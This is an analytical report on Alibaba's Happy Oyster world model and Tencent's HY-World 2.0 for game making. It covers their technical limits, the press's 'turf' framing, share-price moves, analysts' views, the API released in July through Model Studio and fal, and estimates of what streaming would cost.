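| Part of the game | Happy Oyster | HY-World 2.0 | Still to do in an engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walkable village | Up to a minute of 480p video that follows the movement keys | A permanent 3D scene and a mesh for collisions | Add the player's character, villagers and anything that moves |
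| Locked door | Video of a door | The shape of a closed door, joined to its wall | Cut out the door, write the rule for the lock and build the room behind it |
| Score | No stored score | Nothing | Store the number, decide what changes it and display it |
| Two players | No shared mode announced | One scene that both players' computers can load | Send each player's position and actions to the other |

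A locked door is harder to make with Happy Oyster than with a game engine. In an engine, a developer records whether the player has the key, and the door stays shut until that record changes. In Happy Oyster's Directing mode, a user could type that the door is locked, and the model would probably show someone rattling the handle. But the door stays locked only as long as the model keeps generating it closed, so a player who walks away and comes back may find it open.

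HY-World 2.0 never generates the room behind a closed door, because WorldNav keeps the camera paths away from obstacles. The studio would have to make the room separately, perhaps as a second generated world, and join the two in the engine.

A score could appear in a Happy Oyster video, but only as a picture of a number. If the studio kept the real score in a separate program and drew it over the video, that program would have to detect from the images when the player had caught a chicken or found a coin. The program also could not connect to Happy Oyster in April, because Alibaba offered no API.

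The difference is clearest in a game with two players. Both have to see the same village from their own positions, and if one moves a cart, the other has to see it move. A game engine does this by keeping one shared record of where everything is. HY-World 2.0 supplies identical scenery for both players, but not that record. A video model would have to generate two streams that agree in every detail, which is much harder than staying consistent for one viewer, something such models already struggle to do.

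So a studio that starts with HY-World 2.0 has the scenery but still has to make the game. Tencent suggests using it to build maps, prototype levels and prepare assets before production, according to KrASIA. CnTechPost's *Tencent open-sources HY-World 2.0 to turn text into playable 3D worlds* (2026) calls the worlds "playable", but here that means a character can walk around in them. A studio that starts with Happy Oyster has only a concept video, and no part of it goes into the finished game.

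### Google's Genie and World Labs' Marble in April 2026

Google's Genie was the same kind of product as Happy Oyster. Google DeepMind presented Genie 3 in August 2025 and opened Project Genie to some users in January 2026, so Google was well ahead of Alibaba in letting people try the idea. Tencent says Genie 3 and similar models can usually be played for about a minute. Build Fast with AI (2026), a vendor's blog, described Genie 3 as the leader in real-time interaction before HY-World 2.0 appeared. A studio building its village with Genie would have had the same problems with the door, the score and the second player as with Happy Oyster.

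Marble, a closed commercial product from computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs, was the closest equivalent to HY-World 2.0. It also generates scenes made of Gaussian splats, and it costs up to US$95 a month, according to Build Fast with AI. Tencent describes its own results as comparable to Marble's and in places better, with sharper detail and a closer match to the input picture. It supports this with side-by-side images but no scores. Tencent chose the images, so they show that HY-World 2.0 can match Marble but not how often it does. A free alternative of similar quality would threaten World Labs more directly than Alibaba, since Happy Oyster could not give studios 3D scenery.

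### Why Bloomberg named Hunyuan3D

Bloomberg's report named a different Tencent product, the Hunyuan3D series, as Happy Oyster's rival. Hunyuan3D makes single objects, such as a chair or a sword, from text or a picture, while HY-World makes whole scenes. The names are easy to confuse because Zhitong Finance calls HY-World 2.0 the "Hunyuan 3D World Model 2.0" and Tencent offers it through its Hunyuan 3D website.

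Hunyuan3D was the more established of the two. In November 2025, Tencent launched an international version of the Hunyuan3D website, with 20 free generations a day and an API for businesses, and said its open 3D models had been downloaded more than 3 million times. In March 2026, Tencent Cloud (2026) announced that CGTrader, a large marketplace for 3D models, would build the service into its tools. Bloomberg's description of Hunyuan3D as Tencent's main AI product for 3D work was therefore reasonable.

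The Tencent product most like Happy Oyster, however, was HY-World 1.5, which generates video in real time as the user moves. Tencent had released it four months before Alibaba's announcement, so Tencent already had this kind of technology. It had also worked on 3D assets, and in April it promoted them as a better basis for games than streamed video.

### Whether either company timed its release

The two products launched on the same Thursday, but the available evidence does not show that either company timed its launch in response to the other. Neither could have built its product in response to the other's launch. Tencent's comparison with Marble used the version available on 30 March, more than two weeks earlier, and Happy Oyster's privacy policy took effect on 15 April, the day before the launches. When Tencent argues that 3D worlds are better than video, it names Genie 3, Nvidia's Cosmos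 and its own HY-World 1.5, but not Happy Oyster.

Tencent could still have brought the announcement forward by a few days, and it did release HY-World 2.0 before most of the code was ready. That fits a hurried launch, but it equally fits a plan to publish the code in stages. Versions of HY-World had been appearing every four or five months, so a release in April needs no special explanation.

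## April and May 2026: how the press, investors and analysts read the launch

Alibaba and Tencent made their releases on the same Thursday, and several news outlets reported them as a contest. The idea that Alibaba was attacking Tencent's main business came from one news agency.

### Where the "turf" reading came from

The Bloomberg journalist Luz Ding introduced the phrase in *Alibaba moves onto Tencent’s turf with new AI model for 3D video* (Ding, 2026), which said Alibaba was expanding its products "to challenge Tencent Holdings Ltd as it looks to monetise the technology". The report attributes to Alibaba the statements that the model can produce films, video content and games, that Alibaba Token Hub developed it, and that access was limited. It does not attribute the claim about challenging Tencent to anyone, and it quotes no executive, analyst or game developer.

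"Turf" could mean the games market, where Tencent earns about a third of its revenue, or AI models for 3D content. The text of the report fits the second meaning better, since it gives no figures for Tencent's games and the only Tencent product it names is Hunyuan3D. Competing with Hunyuan3D would be a much smaller challenge to Tencent than competing with its game *Honour of Kings*.

Bloomberg's report circulated in at least two versions, one with a sentence about Alibaba's share price and one without. Both include the headline phrase and the sentence about challenging Tencent, so Bloomberg's interpretation of the launch did not depend on how investors responded. On the same day, Wallstreetcn wrote more cautiously that Alibaba faced competition from Tencent and Google in world models, and CnTechPost saw the release of HY-World 2.0 as a sign of competition in AI content generation. Later rewrites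 of the story called the launch a direct push into Tencent's core territory, which most readers would take to mean games.

Alibaba does not appear to have named Tencent or gaming revenue as its target in April or May. Alibaba Cloud's launch article, *Alibaba Launches HappyOyster, a World Model Product for Real-Time Immersive Creation*, compares the product with "traditional video generation tools". In a May stock exchange filing, Alibaba listed Happy Oyster beside Happy Horse as one of the specialised models that complement its Qwen language models. Alibaba said it created Token Hub to sharpen its focus on model-as-a-service, whose customers it describes as developers and larger enterprises.

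The US$100 billion revenue target also points to business customers. Caixin Global's *Alibaba Overhauls Its AI Strategy in High-Stakes Agent Race* (2026) puts the required growth at 45% a year, above the 38% implied by Bloomberg's fivefold increase, presumably because Caixin starts from a lower figure. Alibaba would also need about 40% of a Chinese market for business AI worth US$243 billion by 2030. Tencent's games revenue in 2025 was about US$34.5 billion, so capturing all of it would have covered only about a third of Alibaba's target.

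Happy Oyster was also one of many Alibaba releases. The company had launched three other models between 30 March and 2 April alone, and was preparing another for the end of the month.

### Share prices on 16 April

Alibaba's Hong Kong shares rose as much as 5.8% on the day of the launch, which Bloomberg noted was more than the wider market. They closed at HK$135.80, up 5.6%. In *阿里巴巴股价大涨5.6% 多款大模型亮相*, on the Chinese news site Huanqiu, 勃潺 (2026) put the increase in Alibaba's market value at more than HK$130 billion.

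Tencent's shares rose too. The closing figures below come from LB Select's *Hong Kong Stocks Close* (2026), and the last column lists the reasons given in various reports.

| | Change on 16 April | News that reports connected with the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu | +7.69% | A forecast by the bank Citi that Baidu's AI cloud revenue would grow more than 40% |
| Alibaba | +5.60% | Happy Oyster, a robotics model and higher cloud prices |
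| Hang Seng Tech Index | +3.67% | Economic growth, hopes of peace with Iran and higher cloud prices |
| Tencent | +3.61% | HY-World 2.0 and a growth plan for AI mini-programs |
| Hang Seng Index | +1.72% | Economic growth and hopes of peace with Iran |

The market was already rising when trading began, which RTHK's *HK stocks up amid swelling data and earnings hopes* (2026) attributes to optimism about a deal to end the US war with Iran. China then reported first-quarter economic growth of 5%, which beat forecasts. Business Recorder's *China stocks rise as first-quarter GDP growth beats forecast* (2026) reports that the Hang Seng Tech Index was up 3% by the lunch break and that shares in cloud computing, telecommunications and AI were leading the rally.

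On 15 April, Alibaba Cloud also announced price rises of 2% to 7% for some services on Bailian, its platform for selling the use of AI models. GMT8 Press' *BABA-W(09988) rose more than 3% during trading hours* attributed the rise in Alibaba's shares to these price increases and did not mention Happy Oyster. When the article was published, during trading, the shares were up 2.57%, nearly half of the day's eventual gain. It also cited the brokerage CITIC Securities' view that cloud companies were now raising prices because demand was growing, whereas earlier they had been passing on higher costs. If that is right, the increases could last, and they would affect Alibaba's income much sooner than a product in early access.

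The Huanqiu report gives equal credit to a second AI model, ABot-PhysWorld. The model, from Alibaba's maps service Amap, is meant for robots and had just come first in two international evaluations.

A simple way to isolate the company's own news is to subtract the market's movement from the share's:

5.60% − 3.67% = 1.93 percentage points

On this measure, about a third of Alibaba's gain, or roughly HK$45 billion, was specific to the company. Happy Oyster, the robotics model and the price rises may all have contributed to that third, but daily prices cannot show how much each added. It may also be ordinary variation. To test that, an analyst would need to know how far Alibaba's shares stray from the index on days without news, and would ideally look at prices in the minutes after the announcement. Baidu rose further than Alibaba on expectations for its cloud business, so a Chinese technology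 company's shares could rise that much without a new world model.

The share prices don't support the "turf" reading. Tencent's shares matched the index almost exactly, but they should have lagged behind it if investors had expected Alibaba to take Tencent's games revenue. By contrast, Unity lost nearly a quarter of its value in a day when Google released Project Genie in January. Tencent's result doesn't prove that investors dismissed the threat, because Tencent released HY-World 2.0 on the same day as Happy Oyster, which may have offset some worry about Alibaba.

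### What analysts said about world models in games

Few people with a professional interest in games seem to have commented on Happy Oyster, which is unsurprising for a product with a waiting list. No brokerage appears to have published an assessment of it in April or May, and no game developer outside Alibaba appears to have reviewed it publicly under their own name. But several firms had already written about world models and Chinese games, mostly in response to Genie, and much of their reasoning applies to Happy Oyster.

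Wallstreetcn's *Why AI can't revolutionize game engines in the short term?* (2026) summarises a report that the research firm Bernstein published on 2 February. Bernstein mainly argues that a game has to be deterministic, meaning that the same action under the same conditions always has the same result, while a generative model produces a result that is only likely. Naavik's *Project Genie and the Stock Market's Category Error* similarly argues that a game consists more of the rules it enforces than the world it depicts, and that there is no obvious path from a generated world to a game with consistent rules.

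Bernstein adds that multiplayer games make this problem much worse. Players look for loopholes, so developers keep adjusting the strength of each weapon and character. Developers also have to catch cheats and match opponents of similar skill, and better pictures do not help with any of this. Bernstein therefore expects game engines to keep control of physics, lighting and layout, while AI fills in details such as crowds and random events. On that view, Happy Oyster could still be used in games, but as a component of another company's engine.

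The Chinese brokerage Orient Securities raised a different problem, which is cost. According to Stock News' *Orient Securities* (2026), the firm argued that Genie stopped after 60 seconds because the model's memory of earlier video keeps growing, and that extending a session therefore costs disproportionately more. The arithmetic is easy to follow for a model that generates video in chunks and compares each new chunk with all the earlier ones. The second chunk needs one comparison, the third needs two, and a session of *N* chunks needs

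1 + 2 + … + (*N* − 1) = *N*(*N* − 1)/2

Tripling the length of a session multiplies these comparisons by about nine. They are only part of the computing, so the total increases less than ninefold. A developer can limit the computing by discarding older chunks, but the model may then lose the details of what a room looked like.

Happy Oyster's three-minute limit in Directing mode was three times the limit that Bernstein and Orient Securities had cited for Genie. This weakened any objection based on length alone, but not Bernstein's point about rules.

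Orient Securities was sceptical but accepted that longer sessions might eventually support some story-driven games, though not large online games that run indefinitely. Story-driven games are close to the interactive drama that Alibaba named as a use.

For games more generally, Orient Securities preferred AI editors, which let people describe changes in ordinary language and place the results in a conventional engine. Its leading example was Tencent's editor for *Peacekeeper Elite*, which it credited with more than 33 million daily users. Tian Xiao of Tencent also connected AI with player-made material in an on-stage interview, GamesBeat's *How Tencent sees AI and UGC lowering game dev costs*, and expected the two to reduce costs and lead to new kinds of games. Tencent has an interest in that outcome because it already owns games in which players could make such material.

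### How a tool like Happy Oyster could hurt Tencent

Happy Oyster could threaten Tencent even if it doesn't produce finished games. If a small studio can test ten ideas for what one used to cost, it is more likely to find a good one, and the resulting game will compete with Tencent's for players' time.

Bernstein's figures for Steam, the largest store for PC games, show how this might work. More than 20,000 new games appeared there in 2025. About 1,300 of them received more than 500 reviews, and only 137, or roughly 0.7%, received more than 10,000. If AI tools doubled the number of releases and that percentage stayed the same, another 137 games a year would reach a very large audience.

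Bernstein draws the opposite conclusion from its figures. It argues that AI adds cheap, repetitive games that players soon tire of, so the success rate would fall as the number of releases rose. The disagreement is over whether good ideas or the means to develop them are in short supply. Settling it would take several years of data, rather than one, to see whether the number of hits grows with the number of attempts.

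Tencent would be most exposed outside China. It earns about a third of its games revenue abroad, and anyone can publish a game on Steam without government approval. According to GamesBeat, Tencent also has a major stake in Epic Games, the company behind *Fortnite* and Unreal Engine. If world models replaced part of what engines do, that stake would lose some of its value.

Alibaba could profit without predicting which games would succeed. It would collect cloud fees from every studio that used the model, including those whose games failed. It would also keep earning money from a successful game built on streamed video for as long as people played it. Tencent would have to respond to a rival that gained from the success of all Tencent's smaller competitors.

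Interactive video could also become a separate kind of entertainment. Caixin Global's *Chinese AI Startups Turn to World Models to Reimagine Video Games* (2026), published in August, describes well-funded Chinese start-ups that are betting on this and see the country's 680 million players as an early market. Someone who spends the evening directing a drama has less time for a shooter, even if the drama has no score or opponent, so Bernstein's objection about rules has little force against such a product. So far, though, the funding shows only that investors hope this market will develop.

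### Why Tencent's income may be safe

A generation tool helps make a game, but most of Tencent's earnings come after the game is made. The more than ten-year-old *Honour of Kings* brought in US$2 billion in 2025 from Apple devices in China alone, according to GamesBeat. In its account of the first quarter of 2026, reproduced by GMT8 Press, Tencent credited the growth in domestic player spending to long-running games, along with newer ones such as *Rock Kingdom: World*.

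Keeping such games popular takes constant judgement about what to add and what to change. Bernstein notes that two apparently similar shooters, *Battlefield 6* and *Arc Raiders*, differed considerably in how well they kept players after release. Even experienced teams cannot reliably keep players, and Bernstein sees no evidence that AI can do it for them.

More competition could help Tencent's advertising business. If cheap tools lead to thousands of extra games, their makers will all need to reach players, and many will pay Tencent to advertise inside Weixin. That access becomes more valuable as the market gets more crowded. A publisher's well-known titles also become more useful when players face too many unfamiliar ones.

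The strongest protection is specific to China, where any game that charges players needs a licence from the government's National Press and Publication Administration. JPMorgan based its case on this rule in a report of 8 April, a week before Happy Oyster appeared. Wallstreetcn's *AI Disrupting China's Online Gaming?* (2026) reports that regulators approved about 1,676 domestic games in 2025, 19% more than the year before, while applications grew faster still. If AI makes games cheaper to produce, JPMorgan expects a longer queue for licences and only a limited increase in the number of games on sale. Approval might even slow down, because AI-generated material raises questions about who owns it and whether it complies with the rules. Tencent says it trains its game models on its own material, which should make those questions easier to answer.

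Once a game has a licence, the company can use AI to add levels, characters and events, and players can make their own material inside the game, without waiting for another licence. The benefit grows with the size of the audience. JPMorgan estimates that each dollar spent on AI earns at least ten times as much extra revenue in a remake of a game that 200 million people have played as in a remake of one that 5 million have played. It also cites an AI companion in Tencent's battle royale game that has attracted more than 100 million users, some of whom had previously avoided playing with others.

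JPMorgan concludes that AI strengthens Tencent, and that investors who had marked down its shares were applying a Western argument to a market where it does not hold. Tencent was already working on its own game technology, and in March it took part in more than 20 sessions at the Game Developers Conference in San Francisco, on subjects including rendering, game asset generation and cheat detection. JPMorgan also notes that Tencent sells its own AI services to games companies through Tencent Cloud, so Alibaba would face competition for cloud fees too.

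The licensing argument is good but has limits. Approvals rose 19% in a year, so the cap is hardly fixed, and 1,676 games is about 32 a week. A small studio needs only one licence to release a hit. The rule also does not help Tencent abroad. And Alibaba might benefit from the same exemption as Tencent. If regulators treated an interactive video service as a single game in which users make their own material, one licence could cover any number of generated worlds. Nobody yet knows whether regulators would accept that.

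### No price, benchmark or documentation

Sceptics' more basic complaint in April was that Alibaba had published no price, benchmark results or model documentation. Both sides were therefore arguing about the product without knowing its cost or reliability.

There were no benchmark results, so the main evidence of the model's quality was the demonstrations Alibaba selected. Before committing staff to a project, a studio would also need to know how many people can use the model at once.

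Price matters most for the idea that Alibaba could earn continuing fees from games. A mobile game that only just met Tencent's "evergreen" thresholds, with RMB4 billion a year and 5 million daily players, would receive RMB800 a year for each daily player, or about RMB2.20 a day. If that player spent an hour a day in streamed video, generating the hour would have to cost less than RMB2.20 (about 31 US cents), even before the studio paid for staff, advertising and app store fees. A short interactive drama that viewers paid for separately could support a much higher cost per hour.

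## June and July 2026: version 1.0 and its opening to developers

Alibaba released version 1.0 of Happy Oyster on 17 June and removed the waiting list. Anyone could register on the Chinese website with a phone number, and 新智元, a Chinese publication that covers AI, reports that users received free credits for logging in each day. Alibaba had announced Happy Oyster in April without documentation or a price. By the end of July, developers had documentation but still no price they could use to plan a budget.

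### What changed in version 1.0

In April, users of Wandering mode could walk through a scene and look around. The mode, since renamed Adventure, added sprinting, crouching, jumping and attacking, and characters can also fight with weapons and drive vehicles. Some actions depend on what is in the scene. 量子位's *我把昨晚的梦输入AI，它居然直接把我拉进去玩儿了一把？* (2026), a hands-on report from 19 June, describes a meadow with a horse-drawn cart, where the character could mount the horse and ride away. In a world with a car, the user could switch on the headlights and sound the horn. Users can also save a world and share a link to it.

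Directing mode gained three controls that suit a writer better than having to direct a scene in one uninterrupted take. The user can pause the scene, go back to an earlier point and try a different instruction, or develop two storylines from the same moment and keep both. The user can also attach a picture of a character, and the model is supposed to keep the character's appearance consistent for three minutes.

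The attack button partly removes an obstacle that game makers faced in April, when users could order a fight from outside the scene but could not take part in one. The two modes are still separate, and a developer has to choose one when creating a world. The time limits have hardly changed, with reports in June and July still giving about one minute for Adventure mode and about three for Directing mode.

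### How the model keeps track of a scene

The June reports also describe how the model works in more detail than Alibaba had given in April. Happy Oyster compresses everything it needs to know about the current scene into a latent state, a compact set of numbers that the model learns to write and read. It then updates this summary as the video continues:

*s*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

Here *s*ₜ is the summary at one moment, *a*ₜ is what the user does next, and *F* is the trained model, which produces the new summary and the matching pictures and sound. 量子位 compares the process to a relay race in which each runner hands the next a note describing the world so far.

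If the summary stays the same size, each new chunk of video needs about as much computing as the last, so a session ten times as long needs about ten times as much. That would resolve much of Orient Securities' objection to Genie's cost. However, some detail is lost, because a short summary cannot record every brick in a street.

The new controls in Directing mode follow from the same design. The system lets the user go back by saving copies of the summary at intervals and restarting from one of them. This resembles a saved game, except that the summary has no labelled entries, such as the number of coins or whether a door is locked, that the developer's code can look up and change.

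The model keeps a separate reference for characters and uses it throughout generation. Both publications compare this reference to an identity card. When a character walks behind a pillar and comes out again, the model can check the face and clothes against the reference instead of relying on the last few frames.

The model handles key presses and ordinary language through the same system, so nobody has to program each action in advance. In an example from 新智元, a player presses "attack" and the blow lands, the opponent falls, dust rises and a wine glass drops from a nearby table, all without a script. In a conventional fighting game, the blow would also remove a fixed amount of health, but the model has no stated way to do this.

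Both articles use the relay race and the identity card, so they probably draw on the same material from Alibaba, which sells the product. They should count as one account of the mechanism.

### What hands-on testers reported

新智元 tried several scenes in Adventure mode. In an underground boxing gym, punches and dodges followed the tester's commands, and an opponent staggered backwards when hit. A character in a dungeon used a torch, and the light in the room changed to match. Another character opened the door of a vintage car, got in and drove off. An explorer crossing a snowy ridge left footprints.

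The most informative test of Directing mode was a stage scene from 量子位. The reporter asked for two people having a fierce argument and, after about twenty seconds, typed that they suddenly made up and hugged. The characters' expressions softened, and they moved closer and embraced, while their faces, clothes and hair stayed the same. This is a fair test of the main claim made for the model, because the second instruction contradicts the first and the model has to generate a believable transition between them.

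Neither article reports any faults, response times or number of failed attempts, and both end by encouraging readers to sign up. A developer could conclude from them that the new features work at least some of the time, but not how often they work.

量子位's reporter tried the same scene several times and found that the character's pose differed each time. The article praises this and reasonably infers that the model was generating the movement, not replaying a stored animation. The same variation would worry a game designer, because a fighting game depends on each move having the same reach every time. Bernstein warned about this problem in February.

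A benchmark that the Happy Oyster team was developing with Nanjing University may provide better measurements. 量子位 says the team was leading the work, so the results would be worth comparing with those of benchmarks that Alibaba did not help design.

### The limited test on Model Studio

新智元 had reported that an API would arrive in early July. Alibaba opened it on 19 July through Model Studio, the English name of Alibaba Cloud's Bailian platform. 第一财经's *阿里云百炼正式上线HappyOyster 1.0* (2026), which cites Alibaba Cloud, describes the release as *huice* (literally "grey test"), Chinese software companies' term for a release to a limited share of customers before a general launch.

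Businesses and developers in the test received SDKs for Android, iOS and the web. According to IT之家, the developer's server creates and manages the worlds through the API, while the SDK on the user's phone or computer connects to the video stream, displays it and sends back the user's actions. The app can export a recording afterwards.

This was the most important change for interactive drama since April, when film-makers could not give audiences access to the model. With an SDK, a film-maker can put the model inside an app and let each viewer change the story. A studio could likewise build an app that lets players walk through a world. Until Alibaba made the service generally available, however, only developers admitted to the test could build such apps.

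### Whether game development had lost prominence

In July, IT之家 listed playable worlds, interactive drama and AI companions as the applications customers could build. The list omitted game concept prototyping, one of the three uses in the April announcement, but other reports from the same weeks make it doubtful that Alibaba had moved away from games. DoNews' *阿里云百炼上线世界模型HappyOyster 1.0* (2026) put game development first, although an AI model wrote that summary, so its order is weak evidence of Alibaba's priorities.

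| Date | Source | Uses in the order given |
|---|---|---|
| April | Alibaba Cloud | Real-time film making, interactive drama, game concept prototyping |
| June | 新智元 | Interactive games, virtual companions, interactive short drama, live streaming, tourism |
| July | IT之家 | Playable worlds, interactive drama, AI companions |
| July | DoNews | Game development, interactive short drama, virtual companions, tourism |

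Games moved from the end of the list of uses to the beginning. Film-making disappeared from the list, and companions were the main addition. The intended customer also changed, from studios that would prototype a game and then build the real one with other tools to app developers who can offer a "playable world" directly to the public. On paper, that brings Happy Oyster closer to Tencent's business than it was in April.

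The same IT之家 report is more cautious about the model's strengths. In its description of Directing mode, it lists conversation with digital characters, drama and stage performance, and first-person simulated experiences, but no games. So Alibaba was promoting games more prominently in July, while the strengths it described suited drama and companionship.

新智元 says game studios spend months on a conventional open-world prototype, building assets, setting up physics and programming characters. It says designers can now use Happy Oyster to check levels, test how characters react and get a feel for combat within hours. The claim about combat is believable, but the one about checking levels is harder to accept, because a designer needs to know whether a player failed through a bad decision or because the model generated a wider gap this time.

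### From prompt to recording on fal

Developers outside China got another way to use Happy Oyster in July, when the US company fal added it to its platform, which sells access to AI models from many companies. Fal later marked the model as no longer supported, but fal's documentation is still the most detailed public description of how a program uses Happy Oyster.

fal splits the process into building a world, which lasts, and "travelling" through it, which means running a live session. Suppose a developer wants the documentation's example, a detective adventure in a rainy cyberpunk city.

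The developer's server first sends the description and the choice of Adventure or Directing mode. Adventure mode also requires a choice between first-person and third-person view. The developer can supply an opening picture, or separate pictures and descriptions for the setting and the character. Directing mode requires a choice between 480p and 720p and offers settings for camera movement and how dramatic the story is. The developer can also submit a script of up to 45 acts. An automatic safety check screens the prompts and reference pictures.

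Building the world takes about 30 to 120 seconds, and the server checks every few seconds whether it is ready. The finished world has a permanent identifier, so the same city is available the next day. The documentation contains no guarantee that a street beyond the opening picture will look the same on a second visit.

Next, the server opens a session. It exchanges the developer's secret key for a one-time ticket and a temporary token, and passes these to the player's browser. The browser can then start the stream without receiving the secret key.

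The video travels over WebRTC, the standard that web browsers use for video calls. It comes straight from what fal calls the world engine, without passing through the developer's server. The temporary token belongs to the engine's own "Open Platform", so fal was probably reselling access to computers run by Alibaba or its partners rather than running the model itself. While the stream plays, the developer's server has to signal about every five seconds that the session is still in use. If the signals stop for too long, the session expires and the player has to start a new one.

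In Adventure mode, the app sends a command whenever the player presses or releases a key. Each command has three parts, for movement, camera rotation and interaction. When the player walks forward while turning right, the app sends "Front" and "Mouse_Right", and it sends "None" when the player lets go. In Directing mode, the app sends a sentence, such as one saying that a giant robotic dinosaur suddenly appears.

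Directing mode also has the pause and rewind functions from version 1.0. The app has to pause before rewinding, and it can only rewind in four-second steps, so a user who asks for second 14 will probably land on second 12. This suggests that the system stores its summary of the scene every four seconds, although fal does not explain the interval. Four-second steps are precise enough for a drama, but a fighting game could include several punches in that time.

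When the session ends, the service assembles a recording, and the server collects it. The recording comes in up to four versions, with or without a watermark and with or without the user's instructions on screen.

Throughout this process, the developer's program receives identifiers, status messages and video. It does not receive a list of the objects in the scene, their positions or a notice that a punch has landed. In July a studio could connect a scoring program to Happy Oyster, which it could not do in April, but the program would still have to work out from the video whether the detective had found the clue. The documentation also does not describe a way to put two players into the same session. Several people can enter a world if they have its identifier, but each would apparently travel through a separate version of it.

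### The games in fal's guide

*How To Create Games With AI* shows what an enthusiastic user could make with these tools. Heyn, who wrote the guide, works on search marketing for fal, so it is advertising, but it includes the complete prompts for readers to judge.

The guide builds three games:

- An open-world action game follows two men through San Francisco, with trams, cyclists and traffic around them. Heyn also gives a version set in Miami.
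- *Frozen Velocity* is a racing game in which an orange supercar drives towards an avalanche on a mountain road.
- The last is a cartoon kart racer, in which a small bear rides a motorcycle along a track of coloured glass.

For each world, Heyn writes a long description, uses an image model to turn it into an opening picture, and gives both to Happy Oyster in Adventure mode. The world is ready a couple of minutes later. The player walks with the W, A, S and D keys, sprints with Shift, jumps with the space bar, fights with F and looks around with the arrow keys.

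The prompts describe almost nothing but appearance, such as the camera angle, the light and the spray from the tyres. None of them defines how a player wins or loses. The kart racer is the clearest example. Its prompt specifies a small map and a lap counter reading "3/3". The model can draw the counter, but nothing counts the laps, and the race begins with the counter already on the final lap. The guide also prints the same identifier for both racing games, so a reader can open only one of them.

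Heyn concedes in the guide that Happy Oyster's worlds "do not yet have the consistency, control, or depth of traditional games" and that they lack the perfectly defined rules and lasting game state of a hand-built game. This admission is more persuasive than a similar remark from a competitor because it comes from a company with a reason to make the product sound good. Heyn expects rapid improvement over the next few years.

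### How fal charges

fal bills for the seconds of access it grants, not for the seconds a player uses. When the server requests a token for 60 seconds, the charge for all 60 applies immediately. If the player is still there near the end of the minute, the server requests another token and the stream continues without a break.

A careless developer could therefore pay for a lot of unused time. fal's introductory instructions recommend short tokens, renewed as needed, but the reference section of the same documentation recommends the longest possible token and sets the default at 1,800 seconds (half an hour). If a player leaves after three minutes, a developer who accepted the default has paid for ten times as much time as the player used. Pausing probably costs money too, since the token's time keeps running while a director thinks about the next line.

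The *Happy Oyster* page on fal lists a price of "$0 per compute seconds" without explanation. The model may have been free for a trial period, or fal may never have entered the real rate. Reports on the Model Studio test give no price. Any estimate of what a game would cost therefore has to assume one.

### What a streamed game might cost

The closest products with public prices are Alibaba's text-to-video models. Alibaba Cloud's *Model inference pricing* lists 480p video in the Beijing region at RMB0.45 per second from Happy Horse 1.1 and RMB0.14 from one of the older Wan 2.2 models. At 720p, Happy Horse costs about the same from either seller, at RMB0.90 per second from Alibaba and US$0.14 (about RMB0.98) through fal.

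These models may be a poor guide, because a real-time model has to work much faster. The cost can instead be estimated from the hardware. A real-time stream occupies a computer for as long as the player watches, so it costs at least the rent for that computer. fal rents out an Nvidia H100, a powerful data-centre chip, for as little as US$2.49 an hour. Alibaba does not appear to have published how many chips one stream of Happy Oyster needs. The lowest estimate below assumes one chip per player and no profit for the company supplying it.

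All the prices in this table are assumptions for Happy Oyster, converted at RMB7 to the dollar. The last column covers 10,000 players who each play for 30 minutes a day, or 5,000 hours of video a day.

| Assumed price | One minute | One hour | 10,000 players, one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rented H100 per player, US$2.49 an hour | RMB0.29 | RMB17 | RMB87,000 |
| Same as Wan 2.2, RMB0.14 a second | RMB8.40 | RMB504 | RMB2.5 million |
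| Same as Happy Horse 1.1, RMB0.45 a second | RMB27 | RMB1,620 | RMB8.1 million |

The highest estimate is more than 90 times the lowest, so the table cannot predict a real bill. It can still show whether a free-to-play game that runs on streamed video could be financially viable.

Free-to-play games make money from optional purchases. A game that just met Tencent's "evergreen" thresholds would take in about RMB22,000 a day from 10,000 players, or RMB2.20 each. Even the lowest estimate of the video's cost is four times what the players would spend. The cost would be about 115 times their spending at the Wan 2.2 price and about 370 times at the Happy Horse price.

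For the cost of a chip to match the income of such a game at the lowest estimate, the chip would have to serve four players at once, leaving the game's owner nothing for other costs. Sharing a chip this way is possible if the model is small enough. If a stream needs several chips, the cost per player rises in proportion. At the Wan 2.2 price, the cost would have to fall by more than 99%.

The average also hides the difference between players who pay and those who don't. Many players of free-to-play games never pay, and companies can afford to keep them because each player's own phone renders the graphics. These players are useful as opponents and team-mates, and some start paying later. In a streamed world, a player who spends nothing costs as much to serve as one who spends heavily. If one player in twenty paid (an assumed share), each paying player would have to cover the cost of twenty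 streams. At the lowest estimate, that comes to about RMB174 a day, or more than RMB5,000 a month.

Charging for each session avoids this problem, because nobody watches without paying. A three-minute interactive drama would cost between RMB0.87 and RMB81 to generate. Viewers might well pay enough to cover RMB0.87, but probably not RMB81.

A studio's own experiments are the easiest use to justify. Twenty hours of trials at the highest assumed price would cost RMB32,400, or about US$4,600. That is modest compared with the months of work that 新智元 says a conventional open-world prototype requires.

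## By December 2026: customers, revenue and rivals

Alibaba did not appear to have announced a full release of Happy Oyster more than four months after opening the limited test on Model Studio. Searches for later news return only reports from June and July. A search for a price list or developer documentation on Model Studio finds neither, though Alibaba may be keeping those documents for customers in the test. An outside studio would take a large risk by building an app on the model before Alibaba publishes a price and promises to keep the service running.

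The public had an easier route, because anyone with a phone number had been able to register on the Chinese website since 17 June. On 23 June, however, a reposted copy of the guide by Lao Guo's Learning Space still directed readers to the waiting list that Alibaba had just removed.

### What Alibaba has published about customers

Alibaba often publishes customer numbers for its AI products. In May, Alibaba Group (2026) reported that Model Studio had eight times as many customers in March as a year earlier, but that was before Happy Oyster reached the platform. Alibaba Group's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026), published in August, reports more than 650 outside customers for its Zhenwu AI chips and 250 million people who have tried shopping through its Qwen app's AI features. In November the company said 100,000 businesses were paying for Accio, its AI tool for online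 traders, according to 程 (2026) in *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期*.

The passages on AI models in the May and August announcements contain no such number for Happy Oyster. Alibaba publishes flattering figures for other products, so it would probably have published one here if it had one. But a limited test has few customers by design, so the missing number is weak evidence about demand.

Heyn's guide for fal also includes prompts for a skateboarding game above San Francisco Bay and an endless runner set in a train yard, but these are demonstrations by a company that sells access to the model. They show what a user can try in an afternoon, and no studio has endorsed or funded them.

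### Whether fal still offers the model

fal's technical page for Happy Oyster carries the notice "This model is no longer supported" above a full set of working instructions. The obvious reading is that fal or Alibaba withdrew the model after a short trial. The dates make that doubtful, because the notice was already there on 24 July, at about the time fal launched the model. On 23 November the company's guide still described Happy Oyster as available. The notice may therefore be placeholder text that fal never removed.

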